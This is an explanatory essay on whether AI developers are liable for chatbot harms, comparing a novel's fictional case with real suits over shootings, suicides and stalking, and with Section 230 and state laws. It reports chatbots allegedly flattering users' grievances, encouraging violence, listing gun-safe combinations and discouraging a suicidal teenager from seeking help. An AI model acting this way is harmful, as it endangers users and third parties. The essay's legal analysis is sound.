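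James Gates, of North Carolina, survived and filed his own suit on 5 November 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT was an "echo chamber" for his wife's suspicions while their marriage was failing, and then helped her plan to kill him. An expert on addiction to AI companions makes the same point about Wren in the novel. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, Gates accuses OpenAI of putting engagement before safety.

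The Gates suit is only a month old, and his account should be treated with caution because prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder, then dropped the case in April for lack of evidence. OpenAI told reporters that it had banned the user and given information to the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. The article also reports that chatbot companies in other pending cases have argued that output is protected speech outside product liability law and have denied direct responsibility for users' crimes.

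Another plaintiff's situation is much like the one Becca Randolph would have faced if she had lived. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued over the actions of her former boyfriend. She says he used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that the chatbot encouraged his delusions.

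Randolph's legal position, though, is most like that of the families suing over two mass shootings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded six. Prosecutors have accused Phoenix Ikner, a student, of the shooting and say ChatGPT advised him on when and where to attack. He has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. "It's happened before and it was only a matter of time," she said in a statement that Fortune (2026) published. In the novel, Haller wants to make the same argument, but Judge Ruhlin bars evidence about other AI cases and holds him in contempt when he tries to introduce it.

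An OpenAI spokesman replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers, available from many public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has since asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Joshi has answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate federal suit in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

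If OpenAI has described the conversations accurately, they were nothing like Wren's. But Joshi's case doesn't depend entirely on encouragement, because she also argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a planned attack, according to PBS.

The failure to alert anyone is even more prominent in the suits over Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports the families' claims that OpenAI had already flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent not to tell the authorities. Haller has to prove what Clair did to Aaron, but these families can also ask what the company did about a user it had allegedly identified as dangerous.

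Witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting announced 30 more lawsuits against OpenAI around the start of September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking out of mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss that month. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that in November the company argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, and asked the judge to keep the chat records sealed.

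In early December 2026, the judge ordered the release of the ChatGPT records with most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have done better on redactions than Haller did, although his dispute was about what he could see as the opposing lawyer and theirs was about what the public could see.

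## When is an AI developer liable for what its chatbot says?

Because Tidalwaiv settles, Connelly's jurors never decide whether it has to pay. In a real Los Angeles negligence case, Brenda Randolph would have to prove that the company owed her daughter a duty of care and breached it by doing less than a reasonable company would have. She would also have to prove that the breach caused Becca's death and that she suffered a loss the law compensates. For a product liability claim, she would have to prove that the chatbot was a product and that it was defective, rather than proving duty and breach, but the other requirements are much the same.

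The loss is the easy part, since California lets a parent recover money for the loss of a child's company and support.

### Duty, products and defects

Becca never used Clair, so Tidalwaiv could argue that it owed her no duty. People generally have no duty to control what someone else does, but California's Supreme Court has made exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), it held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient has threatened. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), it upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest sent teenage listeners racing after a disc jockey, until one of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. *Weirum* would help Haller more, because he accuses Tidalwaiv of creating the danger, not merely of failing to stop Aaron. It is still an imperfect match, because the listeners drove recklessly but didn't mean to kill anyone.

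Haller also tells the jury that Clair is a "defective and dangerous product", according to the study guide to *The Proving Ground*. Judge Conway accepted this argument in Garcia's case so far as it concerned the app's design. A California judge might not agree, since in 2023 a Los Angeles judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, while letting users' negligence claims go ahead. If Clair counted as a product, it would matter less that Becca never used it, because California lets injured bystanders sue over defective products.

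Suppose a companion chatbot for teenagers remembers that a boy is angry with a girl, mentions her again the next evening and agrees with everything he says about her. Every copy works as its makers intended, so any defect is in the design. Lawyers for ChatGPT users and their families describe this kind of danger in a petition filed with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They object to the chatbot's lasting memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms and its "heightened sycophancy" (its tendency to flatter and agree).

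A California jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than ordinary users would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, the company has to justify the design. A plaintiff would usually point to a safer alternative, such as a chatbot that stops playing its character and ends the conversation when a user talks about hurting a particular person.

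Failure to warn would be a separate claim. It could apply if the makers knew that the chatbot sometimes encourages violence but told parents only that it was suitable from age 13. This claim is awkward for Randolph because the warning would have gone to Aaron's parents. Garcia could say that she would have kept her own son off the app, but Randolph has to persuade the jury that the Coltons would have done the same. By the time Randolph testifies, the Coltons have settled, and Haller has to subpoena them.

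He has less trouble showing carelessness. He has the memos that Tidalwaiv ignored and Naomi Kitchens's testimony that the company worked on Clair for three years before it hired an ethicist.

### Did Clair cause the killing?

Tidalwaiv's lawyers, the brothers Marcus and Mitchell Mason, focus on causation. California juries decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a trivial one. Conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it. But it doesn't have to be the only cause, so the Masons have to persuade the jury that Aaron would have killed Becca without Clair's encouragement, not just list other causes.

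Marcus Mason starts by getting the detective to confirm that Aaron shoved a teacher before he downloaded Clair. This is a fair point, and it rules out any suggestion that the app turned a peaceful boy violent. But a shove is far less serious than a planned shooting, and many boys who shove someone at school never kill anybody. The Masons could reply that many teenagers also use companion chatbots without killing anybody.

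Neither argument settles much, because the jury has to compare what Aaron did with what he would have done if Tidalwaiv had been careful. In that case he would still have had a chatbot, but it wouldn't have told him that hurting Becca was all right when he complained about her. Nobody can test what he would have done then. Haller's best evidence would be the order of the messages. If Aaron had talked about killing Becca for weeks before Wren approved, he would look more like the Windsor intruder, who had made his plan before he started using a chatbot.

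The Masons' second argument is that Aaron was jealous. Becca was wearing a bracelet whose beads spelled S-A-M, followed by a heart, and Mitchell Mason suggests that Aaron shot her over a boy named Sam Bradley. Her mother says it was a friendship bracelet like the ones Taylor Swift fans exchange. Even if Mason is right, jealousy only explains why Aaron wanted to hurt Becca, and Haller can still argue that Wren helped him decide to do it.

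The gun belonged to Aaron's father, Bruce Colton. Mitchell Mason asks Randolph whether she has sued the manufacturer, Smith & Wesson, and she answers, "Not yet." She would probably lose, because a 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. Blaming the father would help the defence more. California juries can divide fault by percentages, even among people who aren't defendants, so if the jury thought him careless, it could reduce what Tidalwaiv owed while still holding the company liable.

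But he kept the gun in a safe, and Wren's list of combinations included the right one, the Coltons' wedding date. The list changes the argument more than anything else in the transcripts. Haller would otherwise have to show that words affected a boy's state of mind, which is always hard to prove, but the list lets him point to Clair's help in opening the safe. It also makes the violence easier to foresee. A developer might not predict how a lonely teenager will take a line from *Romeo and Juliet*, but it should certainly foresee the danger of a chatbot helping children open gun safes.

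The Masons' best reply is that Aaron could have guessed his parents' wedding date himself. That's possible, though they would have to explain why he hadn't.

### Why a crime against someone else is harder

Even if Clair contributed to the killing, the Masons could argue that Aaron's choice to shoot was an intervening act, one that broke the legal link between Tidalwaiv's carelessness and Becca's death. Courts have traditionally held that a deliberate crime breaks the link, unless the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock after several burglaries, for example, can't excuse himself by blaming the next burglar. Haller would say that a companion chatbot needs guardrails partly because some angry teenagers will talk to it about hurting people. Kitchens's last email would help him show that Tidalwaiv foresaw this.

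Suicide can also break the causal link, but it is often easier to trace to a developer than murder is. The person who died was the company's user, and the company may have had months of his messages. Developers also know that many of their users are at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). Murder is much rarer and so harder to foresee in any one conversation. The victim may have had no dealings with the company, and the killer is an obvious person for the jury to blame.

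The two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, could test the difference. His mother's estate is suing OpenAI in a California state court over her death, and his own estate is suing in a federal court over his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause the second suit because he found "substantial doubt" that the first would settle every issue. He didn't rule on liability. In principle, one jury could blame OpenAI for Soelberg's death while another declined to blame it for his mother's.

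OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case is that it could not have known what was planned. Tidalwaiv would find it hard to argue the same, since Aaron discussed Becca with its chatbot. But no employee read those messages, and it isn't settled whether a company "knows" whatever its software receives. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, developers can no longer defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Haller's trial starts in April 2025, before the law took effect.

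### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's maker?

Technology companies can also invoke Section 230, a 1996 US law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else supplied. The law protected AOL in 1997 from a suit over defamatory posts and Facebook in 2020 from a suit over terrorism (Fortune, 2025).

The protection doesn't cover material that a company helped to make. *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) explains that, under the law, protection depends on who is responsible for the "creation or development" of the content. Tidalwaiv's model composed every message that Wren sent, whereas Facebook's users write their own posts.

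A company might answer that its model only remixes text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail where the harmful statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people rearrange words they have met before too, and are still liable for libel. Wren's nine combinations are a good example of a new statement, since no website listed likely codes for the Coltons' safe. Tidalwaiv would have a somewhat better argument about "hERo", which Wren may have copied from the internet, and about whatever Aaron wrote when he customised the character.

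Courts have ruled only on related questions. In *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, victims of a share fraud sued over advertisements they had seen on Facebook and Instagram. Judge Seeborg refused to give Meta immunity for ads that its AI tools had helped to write, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs later lost on other grounds. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the decision with a 2024 ruling from the same court that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate users' posts. The two rulings are compatible because moderating a post is different from helping to write an ad.

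Massachusetts's highest court went further in a 2026 case about Instagram. It held that Section 230 does not protect Meta from claims about its design choices or about misleading statements on safety, according to *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), a critical commentary. That reasoning would help Randolph, but it comes from another state and concerns social media. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. That overstates these rulings, none of which concerns a chatbot's conversation with a user.

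### What else have courts decided?

Conway's ruling remains the most important one for families, but it only let Garcia try to prove her claims. Two defamation cases are also relevant because they concern a chatbot's own words. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a case over false statements ChatGPT produced about a radio host, Mark Walters. According to the ABA Journal, this was partly because OpenAI warns users that its output is sometimes wrong. Such a warning does much less to protect a company whose chatbot has befriended a troubled teenager, since he may know that it is a program and still do what it suggests.

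Google did worse in Delaware in July 2026, when Judge Meghan Adams let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit over Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. He says Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026). Like Conway, she decided only that the claims could go forward.

No suit over physical harm linked to a chatbot appears to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026. The $375 million in verdicts that Stan mentions came from social media cases.

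### Raine v. OpenAI

With Garcia's case settled, the best-known suit over a child's death is Matthew and Maria Raine's, filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their son Adam, 16, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and took his own life the following April. The Raines call the chatbot his "suicide coach". According to Tuquero, they allege it gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. When he wrote about leaving a sign so someone would find it and stop him, it allegedly advised him not to. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it replied that he did not owe them survival.

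OpenAI calls Adam's death a tragedy but denies responsibility. It says that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke terms forbidding its use for self-harm, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says the family quoted his chats selectively.

The first argument is the one the Masons make about the shoved teacher, and it has the same limits. The terms of use seem a weak defence, because a suicidal 16-year-old is the sort of user who will ignore them. The hundred referrals are better evidence of care, but they could also help the family, since they suggest that the software repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its safeguards get worse in long conversations.

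The Raines have no publicly announced trial date. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, combined their suit with 11 others for joint management and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Soelberg's mother, opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift thinks the litigation could take years.

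Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in October, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Mathias had written about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. The match is striking, but to win, his family will also have to connect those conversations with his death.

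### The states' lawsuits

State governments have begun to sue as well. Florida was the first, filing an 83-page complaint on 1 June 2026 that alleges ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold Altman personally liable, Stan reports. Uthmeier has also proposed a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

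On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children, and cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as examples of misleading assurances. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

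California's attorney general followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he, too, accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, and of developing models that could endanger the public.

These suits may avoid much of Haller's difficulty with causation. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can focus on what the company told them and whether it was true, without having to prove why a particular teenager died. Section 230 is also less of an obstacle, because a company's advertising is its own speech. But a state's victory may not bring families any compensation.

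### Laws for companion chatbots

At least two states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, refer the user to crisis services and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces it. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures against sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

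Apart from the reminders, neither law would have done much to protect Becca Randolph. Both require safeguards for users who may harm themselves, but not for people a user threatens.

### The arguments over liability

The case for holding developers liable is largely the ordinary case for product liability. The company chooses how its chatbot behaves, earns money from it and can change it, while a parent often can't see the conversations. If the company never has to pay for the harm, it has less reason to delay a release or add a filter that users may dislike. Meetali Jain, the founder of Tech Justice Law, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people had contacted her organisation about harms they attribute to chatbots. These complaints make it harder for developers to call such harms unforeseeable, though they don't establish that chatbots caused them.

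Companies and free-speech advocates reply that almost any book, song or film might lead someone to harm himself or others. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes the argument that creators shouldn't have to fear a jury because of what "a tiny fraction of the audience" does. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, answers that calling something speech doesn't automatically protect it, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A chatbot also differs from a song because it replies to one person, often after he has described his problems. The free-speech argument is much stronger when a chatbot gives everyone the same facts a library would.

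The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around its sensible safeguards. This is a good reason to require carelessness or a defect before holding a developer liable, but it doesn't apply to a company that skipped the safeguards.

Privacy is a harder objection, particularly when the victim is someone other than the user. A developer that must prevent crimes has to watch for them, which may mean employees reading private conversations and reporting some to the police. OpenAI already sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers and may alert the police if it sees an imminent threat. As of December 2025, it did not report users at risk of suicide because it considers conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. If courts impose a broad duty to protect people like Becca, other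 users will probably have to accept more surveillance.
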